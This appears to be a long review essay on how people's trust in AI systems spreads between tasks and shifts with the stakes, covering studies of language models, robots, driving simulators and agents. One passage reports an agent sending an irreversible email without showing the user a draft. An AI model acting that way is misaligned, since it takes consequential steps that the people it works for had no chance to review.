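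A failure can also lower trust in another task more than a success raises it, even when the same share of each change carries over. In the memory-test experiment described earlier, it took about three correct recommendations to make up for one wrong one. Suppose that a correctly filed invoice raises the manager's trust in the assistant's filing by two points, a misfiled one lowers it by six, and a quarter of any change carries over to letters. Her trust in the assistant with letters then rises by half a point after a success and falls by one and a half after a failure. An experimenter who looked only at letters would wrongly conclude that distrust spreads more easily. To distinguish the size of the original change from the share that carries over, a study needs to measure trust in both tasks before and after the assistant succeeds for some participants and fails for others.

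The difficulty of a task may also matter more than whether the machine succeeds or fails at it. Laboratory experiments summarised in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) found that people infer too much from AI failures at tasks humans find easy and from AI successes at tasks humans find difficult. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman found in four experiments that people became less likely to rely on an algorithm after it made blatant mistakes, which even people with limited expertise confidently recognise.

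Both findings are relevant to easy first tasks, because people usually start a machine on jobs they could do themselves, where they will recognise any mistake. If the assistant misfiled an invoice that had the supplier's name in large type at the top, the manager would notice at once and might well hesitate to trust it with the letter.

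## Whether people extend trust to the right tasks

The manager who hesitates over a letter because of a misfiled invoice is right to do so only if whatever went wrong with the invoice could also go wrong with the letter. The experiments with the household robot and the simulated car cannot show whether such caution is justified, because they measured how people's trust changed but not how reliable the machine was at the tasks people hadn't seen. Researchers who study language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can measure both. They ask people which questions a model will answer correctly, then give it those questions and mark its answers.

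### From one answer to the next question

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, use the term *human generalisation function* for the way people reason from an answer they have seen to one they haven't. To measure it, they asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed each person a model's answer to a different question and asked for a new estimate for the first. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections and ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles.

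Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change people's beliefs, so the researchers trained a small language model to predict which pairs would, and mostly showed people those. The 18,972 judgements they collected therefore contain far more changes of belief than a random sample would, and can't be used to estimate how often trust carries over in everyday use.

People generalised consistently. Given one pair that changed people's minds and one that did not, the trained model correctly identified which was which about 81 percent of the time. It also predicted more changes after wrong answers than after right ones. For example, it predicted that a correct answer to a simple question about colour would do little to raise people's confidence that a hard chemistry question would be answered correctly, but that a wrong answer would lower it.

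### When a more capable model does worse

Vafa and colleagues give an example of how a better model can produce worse results. Models A and B both do arithmetic perfectly. A can do nothing else, while B can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user who tries both correctly concludes that A is good only for arithmetic. But after seeing B solve some multivariable problems, she wrongly concludes that it can do all three kinds of math.

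Suppose she has ten questions of each kind, and a right answer is worth one point:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions she hands over | 10 | 30 |
| Right and wrong answers | 10 and 0 | 20 and 10 |
| Total if an error costs half a point | 10 | 15 |
| Total if an error costs nine points | 10 | −70 |

B answers every question that A can answer and ten more. It is the better choice when the penalty for errors is small but a much worse one when the penalty is large, because the user also gives it questions it gets wrong. If she knew which questions those were, she would give it only the 20 it can answer and score 20 points at either penalty.

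To test real models, the researchers assumed that a person uses a model whenever their belief in its success exceeds the break-even probability, here α/(1 + α), where α is the cost of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. They then scored each answer as

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the person's belief that the model will get it right. A model scores well if people are confident about the questions it gets right and doubtful about the ones it gets wrong. The average scores, scaled to run from 0 to 1, included these:

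| Confidence needed to use the model | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, by far the most capable of the eight models tested, scored best when errors mattered little and worst when they mattered most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, and so perform worse on the questions people choose to give them.

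The data are good evidence that people struggled to see where GPT-4 would fail, but not that they would have lost more by using it. Nobody in the survey decided where to use GPT-4. The beliefs in the score are the trained model's estimates of what people would think after seeing one answer to a randomly chosen question. At the 99 percent threshold, the score is roughly people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong, so the gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca means that people would be a point or two more confident about GPT-4's failures. This is probably because GPT-4 gets more of the example questions right, which makes people slightly more confident about everything. The scaling also cancels out the number of errors, so making fewer errors doesn't improve GPT-4's score. People's average confidence in the questions GPT-4 got wrong was a little over 60 percent, far below the 99 percent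 they would supposedly need to use it.

### Judging a machine by what people find hard

Model B fools its user because she assumes that anything able to do harder maths can do easier maths. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this assumption *human projection*. In their theory, people credit a machine with a single level of ability in a field and judge each task by a perceived difficulty:

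perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the machine

The degree of projection, λ, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a task's difficulty is 10 for people and 60 for the machine. Someone with a λ of 0.8 will estimate the difficulty for the machine at 20 and expect the task to be fairly easy for it.

Dreyfuss and Raux compared how the 2023 version of ChatGPT did on 414 multiple-choice questions from school mathematics tests with how people expected it to do. ChatGPT got 82 percent right, compared with 67 percent for the average adult, and was about as accurate on questions people found hard as on those they found easy. But the 911 people who predicted its results trusted it too much on the easiest questions, expecting it to get about 90 percent right, and too little on the hardest, expecting only 65 percent.

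The same assumption shaped what people learned from examples. The researchers showed people ChatGPT's answer to one question, then asked again how they expected it to do on a different, hard one. They estimated that a correct answer to a question that is very hard for humans raised expectations by about 13 percentage points more than a correct answer to a very easy one. A failure on a very easy question lowered expectations by about five points more than a failure on a hard one.

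Practice did not reliably correct the mistake. In a second experiment, 117 people assigned 60 maths questions one at a time to either a human or an AI and learned whether their choice had succeeded. Humans got 78 percent of the easy questions right and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI got 66 percent of both. The best policy was therefore to give humans the easy questions and the AI the hard ones.

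After 60 rounds, 34 percent of the people who had worked with an AI that had a name and typed out its answers chose it for everything. When the researchers presented the AI as a plain "black box", only 15 percent did so, and 73 percent found the best policy, compared with 55 percent of the first group. Using the AI for everything lowered scores only slightly, since someone who did so on all 20 of the final questions could expect about 13 right answers instead of 14. But these people had seen far more feedback than most users get, and the AI's success rates never changed.

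Projection can also make people give up on a useful machine. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by Dewey, a parenting chatbot that gave very helpful answers most of the time. The mistaken answers were all useless, but some were closer than others to what the user wanted. A question about which car seat to buy, for example, might get advice about where to install one or, more strangely, about brands of baby food. After the stranger mistakes, 39 percent of participants asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49 percent after the more understandable ones.

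### Easy tasks without a safe zone

People could safely project their own sense of difficulty onto machines if the same tasks were hard for both, and to some extent they are. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023 on sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting text. They rated each question by how often people expected the average person to fail it. In almost every case, the models made more errors as this rating rose.

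This seems to contradict the maths results, but the range of difficulty was much wider here. The sums, for instance, ran from one digit to 100 digits. How hard people find a question can be a good guide across a range that wide but a poor one among ordinary school questions.

A person choosing minor tasks needs to know whether easy questions are safe to give a model, and in the study they mostly weren't. Even the latest models failed at some very simple questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and hard questions, and science was the only subject with a range of easy questions where it made almost no errors. Wording could matter too. A model might fail at "Add 3913 and 92" but answer correctly when the same sum was written as "3913 + 92 =", a difference that would not affect a person.

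People did not reliably catch these errors. When Zhou and colleagues asked participants to mark the models' answers, the risk of accepting a wrong answer was low only for easy sums and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. The newer models more often gave plausible wrong answers, whereas the older ones had often given no usable answer, so users could at least tell that the model had failed.

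### Whether newer models fail in more predictable places

These models are now several generations old, and the study left out models that reason at length before answering. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* tested such models in 2025 and found that they still failed at problems people find easy. One of its tests changed famous puzzles to make their answers trivial. Some models got these wrong even though they could handle the same logic when it was described differently.

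*The Shared Word* (2026) makes it possible to compare an older model with a much newer one on the same Dutch word puzzles. Here is how often each was right, depending on whether three human attempts had all failed or all succeeded:

| | All three people wrong | All three people right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 31.8% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (maximum reasoning) | 72.5% | 95.3% |

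The newer model is much more reliable than the older one on easy puzzles, although it still misses about one in 21. Whether its errors are more predictable depends on the measure. The gap in error rates between hard and easy puzzles has halved, from 46 percentage points to 23, but the older model was about three times as likely to make an error on a hard puzzle as on an easy one, and the newer model is about six times as likely. These figures are rough because there were only 43 puzzles that none of the three people solved.

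Other recent results are mixed on how closely models' difficulties and errors resemble people's. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that the more one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, reasoned before answering, the less its difficulties resembled people's. The model also wrote more on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them comfortably, so a user who takes a long answer as a sign of trouble will often be wrong. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 142 people and 46 models made similar mistakes about cause and effect, but the strongest models matched people less closely. By contrast, *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that on a set of visual puzzles, weaker models' errors were easier to tell apart from human ones.

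The kind of training may also matter. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested small models on deliberately confusing code. Models trained to reason tended to fail on the tasks people found hard, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.47, while the success of models trained for coding or following instructions was almost unrelated to people's success.

Small changes in a request can also still cause unexpected failures. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter score for consistency across slightly different versions of each request. On requests that specified a number of words, GPT-5 scored 96 percent for ordinary accuracy and 88 percent on the stricter measure, while Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, scored 83 and 40 percent.

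Newer models fail less often, so trusting them with a given task is more likely to turn out well. But an office manager still can't use her own sense of difficulty to predict which requests will go wrong, and the evidence here doesn't settle whether newer models' failures are more predictable.

### Whether experience of AI helps

People may also have become better judges of AI since 2023. The closest evidence is *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), in which 577 American adults saw an AI tool's attempts at drawing ten diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

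More failures lowered bids, from 27 cents after one failure to 21 after five. But people who saw failures on simple diagrams bid almost as much as those who saw failures on complex ones (23 and 25 cents, not a significant difference). This partly contradicts Dreyfuss and Raux, whose theory predicts that failures on easy tasks damage trust more.

The exception was people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. They bid significantly less after five failures if those failures were on simple diagrams. Familiarity with AI might weaken projection, but this analysis was exploratory and measured familiarity by how often people follow AI in the media and similar sources, not how often they use it.

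The main comparison can't show whether people trusted the tool on the right diagrams either, because it averages bids across all diagrams. A sensible person who had watched the tool fail on simple diagrams would bid less for new simple ones and more for complex ones, which could leave her average unchanged. Comparing bids for each kind of diagram would be a better test.

Information about a machine's weaknesses seems to help people learn from practice. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), people labelled 30 items with an AI's help, and some received descriptions of how it tended to fail. On two of the three tasks, judging reviews and identifying birds, those people did better overall and improved over time. With the reviews, they started no better than people without the descriptions and did better only after practice.

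There is still little evidence about practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) pooled results from earlier experiments and found only ten studies that told participants how well they were doing during the main task. Most involved sorting or prediction, such as screening baggage X-rays. These studies can't show whether four months with one assistant would teach the manager where it fails.

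### Choosing minor tasks that test the machine

Some people already run small trials of their own. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) describes participants who tried out an AI partner on moves that seemed obvious, to help them decide when to rely on it later. A failure on such a move is useful to know about, but a success may reveal little about how the AI will handle harder moves, because the moves that look easy to a person may not be the ones that are easy for the AI.

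People can misplace their trust even when the low-stakes task looks like the high-stakes one. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), by the economist Joshua Gans, cites a field experiment in which AI greatly improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar. The low-stakes tasks need to include whatever makes the machine fail on the high-stakes one, even if it would never make a person fail.

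Sorting a machine's past errors by cause can help show which tasks it is likely to get wrong. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that the models answered nearly all the questions correctly, and that their errors were concentrated in probability calculations and in areas where the science was still changing. A clinic that wanted help estimating inherited risks would therefore learn more from testing a model on 20 small probability problems than on 200 questions about settled facts. A second model might not catch the errors, because different models gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions.

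Each trial also needs repeating. *Beyond accuracy* describes a test of twelve models for automating student assessment, in which each model was run three times. Several were flawless on one run and failed completely on another.

Suppose the manager's assistant misses forgeries because it judges letters by their wording and compares account numbers carelessly, a mistake she would never make with the two numbers side by side. A good minor task would be to check the account numbers on 40-euro invoices against the ones on file, with a few wrong digits planted. She would learn much more from this about how the assistant would handle Friday's letter than from a graceful reply to an angry customer, though the reply would probably impress her more. But she can choose this task only if she knows about the weakness, and she is unlikely to have discovered it from months of routine filing. The mass trial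 with forged letters could reveal it if the maker sorted the missed forgeries by cause and told its customers what it found.

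## Experiments that raise the stakes

Suppose the office manager has chosen her minor tasks well, and months of checking account numbers on 40-euro invoices have shown that her assistant notices a changed digit. Friday's letter calls for the same check with 60,000 euros at risk. The third step of the chain is whether her trust survives that change, and the fourth is whether she acts on that trust. To test either step, an experimenter has to make the consequences of errors more serious, within the limits set by ethics and budgets. In the studies below, "high stakes" meant a loss of 40 dollars, a virtual fall, a staged fire, or a company's collapse that students read about and were asked to imagine.

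### A riskier drive

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 people in a driving simulator. The car steered itself along 33 kilometres of motorway, and the drivers could watch YouTube as long as they stayed ready to take over. Everyone's first drive was in sunshine, with a car that behaved well. The second drive was riskier in three ways. Heavy rain cut visibility, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and the drivers believed that half their fee depended on how well they drove. (They all received the full fee afterwards.) The averages were:

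| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Times the driver took over | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of looking time spent on the video | 42% | 27% |

Trust and reliance fell together, and all three differences were large. But only the money raised the stakes without making an accident more likely. A car that drifts in heavy rain is probably less reliable, so a driver with well-calibrated trust should trust it less. Ebinger and colleagues define risk as the probability and severity of harm combined, so varying both suits their purpose, but the experiment can't show the effect of severity alone.

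The safe drive also came first, as the usual advice recommends. Trust still fell by almost two points after a quarter of an hour of good driving. The safe drive may have made the drop smaller, but there is no way to tell, because no group did the rainy drive without it. The researchers had also told the drivers that each drive used a different version of the system, which gave the drivers a good reason to disregard the first drive.

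### Changing only the cost of an error

A better test keeps the machine and the task the same and changes only how much harm a mistake causes. Ebinger and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that comes close to this design, in which trust and reliance diverged under risk. Its 65 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and played technicians on another planet who had to walk out along a ramp to repair a transmitter. They first used instrument readings to work out which protective coating the ramp needed, if any. With the wrong coating the ramp cracked, and anyone who turned back too slowly fell. The ramp was half a metre above the ground in half of the trials and 70 metres in the rest.

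For 34 of the participants, an automated diagnostic aid identified the exact problem and the right coating, so they could skip the readings, although the instructions told them always to check. The aid never made a mistake. The other 31 had a simpler aid that only narrowed down the possibilities, so they still needed the readings.

People felt more at risk at 70 metres but reported about the same trust in the aid at both heights. However, those with the full diagnosis checked more of the readings when the ramp was high, which matches the sensible response in the earlier invoice example.

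This experiment is probably the clearest evidence that trust can survive a rise in stakes, but it has limits. Participants knew the fall was virtual, and they felt less at risk as the session went on, especially at the greater height. They could also respond to danger by checking more. In an unclear case there is nothing to check, so if the manager became similarly cautious on Friday, she could only refuse to pay.

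Stakes may also affect how closely people's behaviour follows their trust. Chancey and colleagues (2017) warned only some participants that a poor performance would prolong the session without extra pay. In the warned group, but not the other, trust explained the link between an automated aid's reliability and people's willingness to comply with it. Someone who doubts an aid may accept its advice anyway if a wrong answer has no consequences, because disagreeing takes effort.

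That is a problem for anyone who judges a trial period by what people do in it. The manager might approve every suggestion about 40-euro invoices because none is worth disputing. Her employer could see several hundred approvals in the log, conclude that she trusts the assistant, and then be surprised when she refuses its first high-stakes recommendation.

### Real money at risk

In *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, a report to the US Air Force, Shaw (2022) describes an experiment with real money at stake. Thirty people received 50 dollars each and played a seven-minute air-defence game. Each player guarded one zone with four drones, while an automated partner guarded another with four more. Players who scored too low would lose 10 dollars in one group and 40 dollars in the other.

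Players could shoot down enemies in their partner's zone, but it was often better not to. Shooting one of the more valuable enemies there earned 30 points. If the player left it alone, the partner earned the team 50 points by destroying it, and the team lost 30 if it got through. For a player who never missed, leaving it alone was better on average when

50p − 30(1 − p) > 30

where p is the partner's chance of success. The break-even probability is therefore 0.75, and the points for the less valuable enemies give the same figure. The dollars do not appear in the calculation. They depended on the total score, so a player who wanted to keep the money should have used the same strategy whether 10 or 40 dollars were at risk.

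Players with 40 dollars at risk intervened more and let fewer enemies through, but their scores were not significantly higher, presumably because each target they took from their partner earned fewer points. Shaw concludes that high stakes may make people rely too little on automation and give themselves unnecessary work. The report treats interventions as a measure of trust and gives no questionnaire results for this experiment, so the players may have trusted their partner as much as ever but wanted to do more themselves when they had more to lose.

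Other results are mixed. Ebinger and colleagues cite a driving game in which people took over more often in extreme scenes, such as a road with burning cars or corpses on it. They also cite a study in which riskier conditions did not make people rely less on navigation advice.

### Avoiding a machine that does better

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) tested whether people avoid a machine at high stakes even when the only alternative is less likely to succeed. Each student imagined running a business that could use either an algorithm with a 70 percent success rate or human experts with a 60 percent rate. Three versions of the story had serious consequences (driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal cases), and three had trivial ones (matching couples, choosing recipes and forecasting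 the weather). Students received two euros for taking part and four more if the service succeeded, so choosing the algorithm would earn them 4.80 euros on average, compared with 4.40 for the experts.

The algorithm was the better choice in every version, but people rejected it more often as the consequences became more serious. The researchers call this a tragedy because people avoid the better option when it matters most.

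But driving and recipe selection differ in much more than their consequences. A student might doubt that any algorithm drives better than a chauffeur, whatever the instructions say. In a follow-up, *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) therefore gave all 150 participants the same story. A company had to choose between advice from a management consultant, who was right 60 percent of the time, and a computer program, which was right 70 percent of the time. In one version the decision hardly affected profits, and in the other a mistake could destroy the company.

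The share choosing the consultant rose from 17 percent in the trivial version to 31 percent in the serious one. If the stakes had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. The increase was much bigger among the 99 business students, from 12 to 36 percent. Judging from the paper's figures, the share among the other 51 students fell from 30 percent (7 of 23) to 21 percent (6 of 28). Business students may have found the story easier to imagine, as the researchers suggest, but a result that appears in one group and reverses in the other needs replication. The decisions also had no effect on a real company, and students earned one euro for a successful decision in both versions.

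Participants in both experiments read the algorithm's success rate instead of learning it from experience. Some may have preferred an expert because they didn't believe the figure. Others may have believed it but wanted an expert to share the blame if the company collapsed. If they wanted to share the blame, a long record of success on minor tasks would not persuade them to choose the algorithm.

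### Errors with worse consequences

In the experiments described so far, people decided how much to rely on a machine before anything went wrong. Stakes also matter after an error, because some errors do more damage than others.

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, had 364 people watch an AI system sort 14 images. Some played military operators looking for security risks, and others played social-media moderators protecting children. The system made no errors for some participants and one error for the rest, which came first, last or at a random point. The error was always a false alarm about something harmless. Another 117 people had already rated how serious each possible mistake would be.

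Average trust was 3.03 out of 5 in the high-severity groups and 3.27 in the low-severity groups. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious error came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last. One participant wrote that the system had made only one mistake, "but it was a really big one."

One mistake in 14 is the same error rate however serious the mistake is, so severity would make no difference if trust were only an estimate of how often the system is right. People may have included the consequences in their idea of trust, and they may also have thought that serious mistakes revealed more about the system. Another participant complained that the error could have killed people and that a human would not have made it. This sounds like the projection that Dreyfuss and Raux describe, in which failing at something people find easy is especially damaging to trust. The most serious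 false alarms may also have been the most obviously absurd.

Freel and colleagues overstate their evidence when they conclude that people are less forgiving in a high-stakes setting. They found significant differences between the military groups and none between the social-media groups, but the overall analysis found no significant effect of the setting, either on its own or in combination with severity and timing. With 16 groups of about 23 people, differences can easily reach significance in one setting and narrowly miss it in the other. The high stakes were also imaginary, since participants only pictured themselves in a military role.

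Late errors probably did more damage because participants rated their trust only once, after the last image, so those who saw the error last had no chance to recover from it. On the third drive in the motorway experiment, the car swerved strongly into the next lane twice, near the start for half of the drivers and near the end for the others. Ebinger and colleagues asked about trust eight times during the drive, including just before and after each failure. Trust fell by 31 percent after an early failure and 35 percent after a late one, not a significant difference. In the early-failure group, trust was already rising ten seconds after the second failure ended, and it eventually recovered fully. Drivers also watched the road more after the failure, then went back to their videos.

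So a late error leaves less time for trust to recover, though it may not hurt trust more than an early one does. If the assistant misread an account number on Monday and then worked well all week, the manager might have stopped worrying by Friday. The same mistake on Friday afternoon could make her refuse to pay, even though the assistant's overall record would be the same.

### Following a robot out of a fire

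People do not always become more careful when the danger rises. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after first seeing it at work in calm conditions.

At the start of the experiment, a robot led each participant to a meeting room, going directly there for half of them and taking a detour through the wrong room for the other half. The participant then waited behind a closed door while artificial smoke filled the corridor and set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which pointed them towards an exit they had not used before. They could also leave the way they had come in. All 26 followed the robot, including those it had led through the wrong room a few minutes earlier.

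The researchers then ran smaller tests to find out what would make people stop following the robot. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, people stopped only when the robot made mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some went where it pointed, in some cases towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The researchers suggested that participants may have realised there was no real danger, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. They also suggested that some may have followed it out of politeness, and that the students among them may have been unusually trusting of technology. Robinette told Computerworld, in *people trusted robot an emergency even when it led them astray* (2016), that people generally trust their GPS, "maybe a little bit too much," and that he was a bit surprised to see the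 same with robots.

The early failure may not have seemed very relevant either. The robot did eventually reach the meeting room, and its detour took only a little of the participants' time. Finding a room is also a different task from knowing the fire exits, so someone who thought the robot had a faulty map of the offices could still have supposed that a fire-safety engineer had programmed the exits. And if both routes seemed to lead outside, following the robot would not have seemed very risky. A person who reasoned this way would have followed the robot without trusting it much, so the result is better evidence about reliance than about trust.

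For these reasons, the experiment does not prove that people in a real fire would ignore what they had just learned about a robot, but it does show that a robot's poor record on a minor task may not stop them from following it later. Chen and colleagues' simulated robot dropped bottles on purpose so that the person would stop it from taking the glass. In the evacuation, a comparable warning had no visible effect. But Computerworld reports that in other experiments without an emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Those experiments may have differed in other ways, but they suggest that people can notice a robot's errors and still do as it says once the alarm goes off.

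The evacuation experiment cannot show whether a good record makes people more likely to follow a robot in an emergency. Everyone whose robot had earlier taken the wrong route still followed it, so a good record could not have raised the rate any further. Detecting a benefit would require an emergency in which some people normally refuse to follow the robot.

*Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (Wagner, 2024), the summary of a later talk by one of the researchers, concludes that people tend to overtrust robots and raises the possibility that fight-or-flight instincts affect their decisions. The manager's situation is less frightening than a smoke-filled corridor, but she also has little time, only twenty minutes, and instructions from a machine. She might accept its verdict on the letter even if it had made a silly mistake that morning.

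### Emails that nobody can unsend

In the experiments so far, the stakes came from the setting. When a person gives an AI agent a series of different jobs, the stakes can change from one job to the next, because the agent may find a file and then write to a customer. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied this in *Assistant or Actor?* with 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can read and write files, run commands and send messages.

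Each student used the agent for five tasks and then rated it from 1 to 5 on several points, including how well it had done, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The average ratings were:

| Task | Stakes | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
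| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students trusted the agent least with the email and about equally with the schedule and the assignment, so trust did not fall steadily as the stakes rose. Pochampally and colleagues attribute the lower trust with the email to the fact that nobody can take an email back and somebody else sees it. All 20 students complained that the agent had sent the email without showing them a draft. One acknowledged having asked the agent to send it but still thought it should have stopped for a review first.

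The assignment check carried higher stakes, but the agent only named a file as the right one, and a student could look at it before submitting anything. The researchers classed both tasks as irreversible, which is misleading because the agent took an irreversible step only in the email task.

The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in too many ways to identify what caused the drop in trust. Sending an email is irreversible, visible to others and socially delicate, and the agent did it without asking. Students also thought the agent had done worst on this task, so some of the drop may be an ordinary response to weaker work. A better experiment would use the same email throughout and vary whether the student could recall it after it was sent and whether anyone else would see it.

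Task order is another problem. Every student did the tasks in the order shown in the table, so the email always came after one harmless file search. The students may have been more comfortable with the agent by the time they reached the assignment. If half of them had started with the email, the researchers could have tested whether the file search made people more willing to let the agent send it.

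The wish for approval is not necessarily a sign of low trust. A quick look at a draft is worthwhile whenever

(1 − p) × L > c

where p is the chance that the draft is fine, L is the loss if a bad one goes out, and c is the cost of looking, assuming that the look would catch the mistake. Suppose the office manager thinks that 98 in 100 of her assistant's emails to customers are fine, and that a bad one costs her 100 euros in goodwill. Checking each draft is worth up to two euros to her, and it takes less than a minute. If she could correct a bad email afterwards for one euro, checking would be worth only two cents. She would then let the assistant send its emails unchecked, although she trusted it exactly as much as before.

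An irreversible action can therefore make people want more control without changing their trust much. The students reported less trust in the agent with the email, but their wish to approve its actions changed far more. That wish differed significantly between the email and every other task, while trust did not differ significantly between the email and the schedule.

### Whether carry-over and task-by-task trust can both be true

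Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people set their trust task by task, while Biswas and colleagues found that trust carried over when one assistant did three unrelated jobs. These results are compatible because, in the Gaussian process model, trust can differ a lot between tasks and still shift a little on all of them after one success.

The effect sizes are also compatible. The five points out of 100 that carried over between those jobs equal 0.2 points on the students' 1-to-5 scale, whereas the students' trust was 0.8 points lower for the email than for the file search. An effect of 0.2 would be very hard to detect with only 20 students, and the fixed task order would have made it impossible to identify anyway.

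The two experiments also measured trust at different times. Biswas and colleagues asked people for an estimate before they had seen the assistant attempt the new job, when they had mostly earlier experience to go on. The students rated their trust after watching the agent do each task, so they could judge it on what it had just done. Pochampally and colleagues suggest another possibility, that people carry over their opinion of an agent's competence but decide separately how much freedom to give it for each kind of action. This is plausible and would explain why the students wanted so much control over the email but so little over the internship comparison that followed. But the experiment did not test it, since all 20 students had the same earlier experience.

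Both could apply to the manager on Friday. Months of good filing might make her slightly more confident in the assistant's judgment of the letter, while she would want to approve the payment herself because she could not get the money back. But her approval would not protect her from a forgery. A student can tell whether an email draft is rude by reading it, but the manager could study the payment form for the full twenty minutes and still not know who owns the account.

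### What people say they want when the stakes are high

Researchers can also ask people what they would want. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 Americans to choose among three imaginary AI systems that were equally accurate. One could not explain its decisions. Another explained them accurately but reasoned in an unfamiliar way. The last was also open about its reasoning, which resembled a thoughtful person's.

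A clear majority chose the humanlike system for five of the survey's 16 uses, including advice on moral dilemmas, the allocation of medical resources, bail decisions and military targeting. People were least likely to care which system they had for forecasting the weather or scheduling meetings. In more detailed questions about self-driving cars and kidney transplants, they were more likely to call humanlike decision-making very desirable or essential when the stakes were higher.

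The students who used OpenClaw expressed similar caution. On average they agreed that it was better suited to low-stakes tasks than high-stakes ones (4.05 out of 5) and that they wanted to approve important actions (4.60). Nine of the 20 would have used it only for low-risk personal tasks. Pochampally and colleagues also surveyed 64 students to recruit participants, and only 6 percent of them preferred to delegate fully to an automated system.

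These answers suggest that people want different things from a machine as the stakes rise, and that a record of correct results may not satisfy someone who also wants to understand the reasoning. If so, the manager can't fully answer her question by looking at hundreds of well-filed invoices. She knows the assistant found nothing wrong with the letter, but she may want to know what it looked for.

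Stated preferences cannot show how much people would give up to get what they want. Keswani and colleagues told their participants that all three systems were equally accurate, so choosing the humanlike one meant giving up no accuracy. In Filiz and colleagues' follow-up experiment, the program was better than the consultant, and the students' pay depended on success. When the company's survival was at stake, 69 percent still chose the program. Nobody in Keswani's survey had used the systems, so the answers cannot show whether months of good results would have made people less particular.

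People may also act differently than they expect. Someone who asks for a confirmation step may soon click through it without reading. If Robinette and colleagues had only described their experiment to people, probably few would have said they would follow a robot out of a fire minutes after it got lost on the way to a meeting room.

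## Systems in use: field observation, incidents and staged authority

By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, waits for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can switch on automatic approval and let it work through a whole session without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often they do so as they gain experience. It is one of the few sources on people who have worked with the same AI system hundreds of times on their own projects.

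### Coding agents: fewer approvals, more interruptions

Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose with experience. People with about ten sessions stopped the agent in 5 percent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), and more experienced people did so in around 9 percent.

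The two trends are compatible, because an interruption need not be a sign of distrust. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one before it happens, so she rarely has to interrupt. Once she switches approvals off, she can only watch and interrupt. Anthropic interprets the figures as a move from checking each action to monitoring the work.

A rough calculation suggests that the move to automatic approval doesn't fully explain the rise in interruptions. Suppose people interrupt at one fixed rate when they approve each action and at another when they don't, and that both kinds of session have equally many turns. Those rates would have to be 1 percent and 21 percent, respectively, for the overall rate to rise from 5 to 9 percent as automatic approval goes from 20 to 40 percent. A gap that wide is possible, but experienced users probably also interrupt more within the same kind of session.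 Anthropic suggests that they may take on harder tasks, which require more human input.

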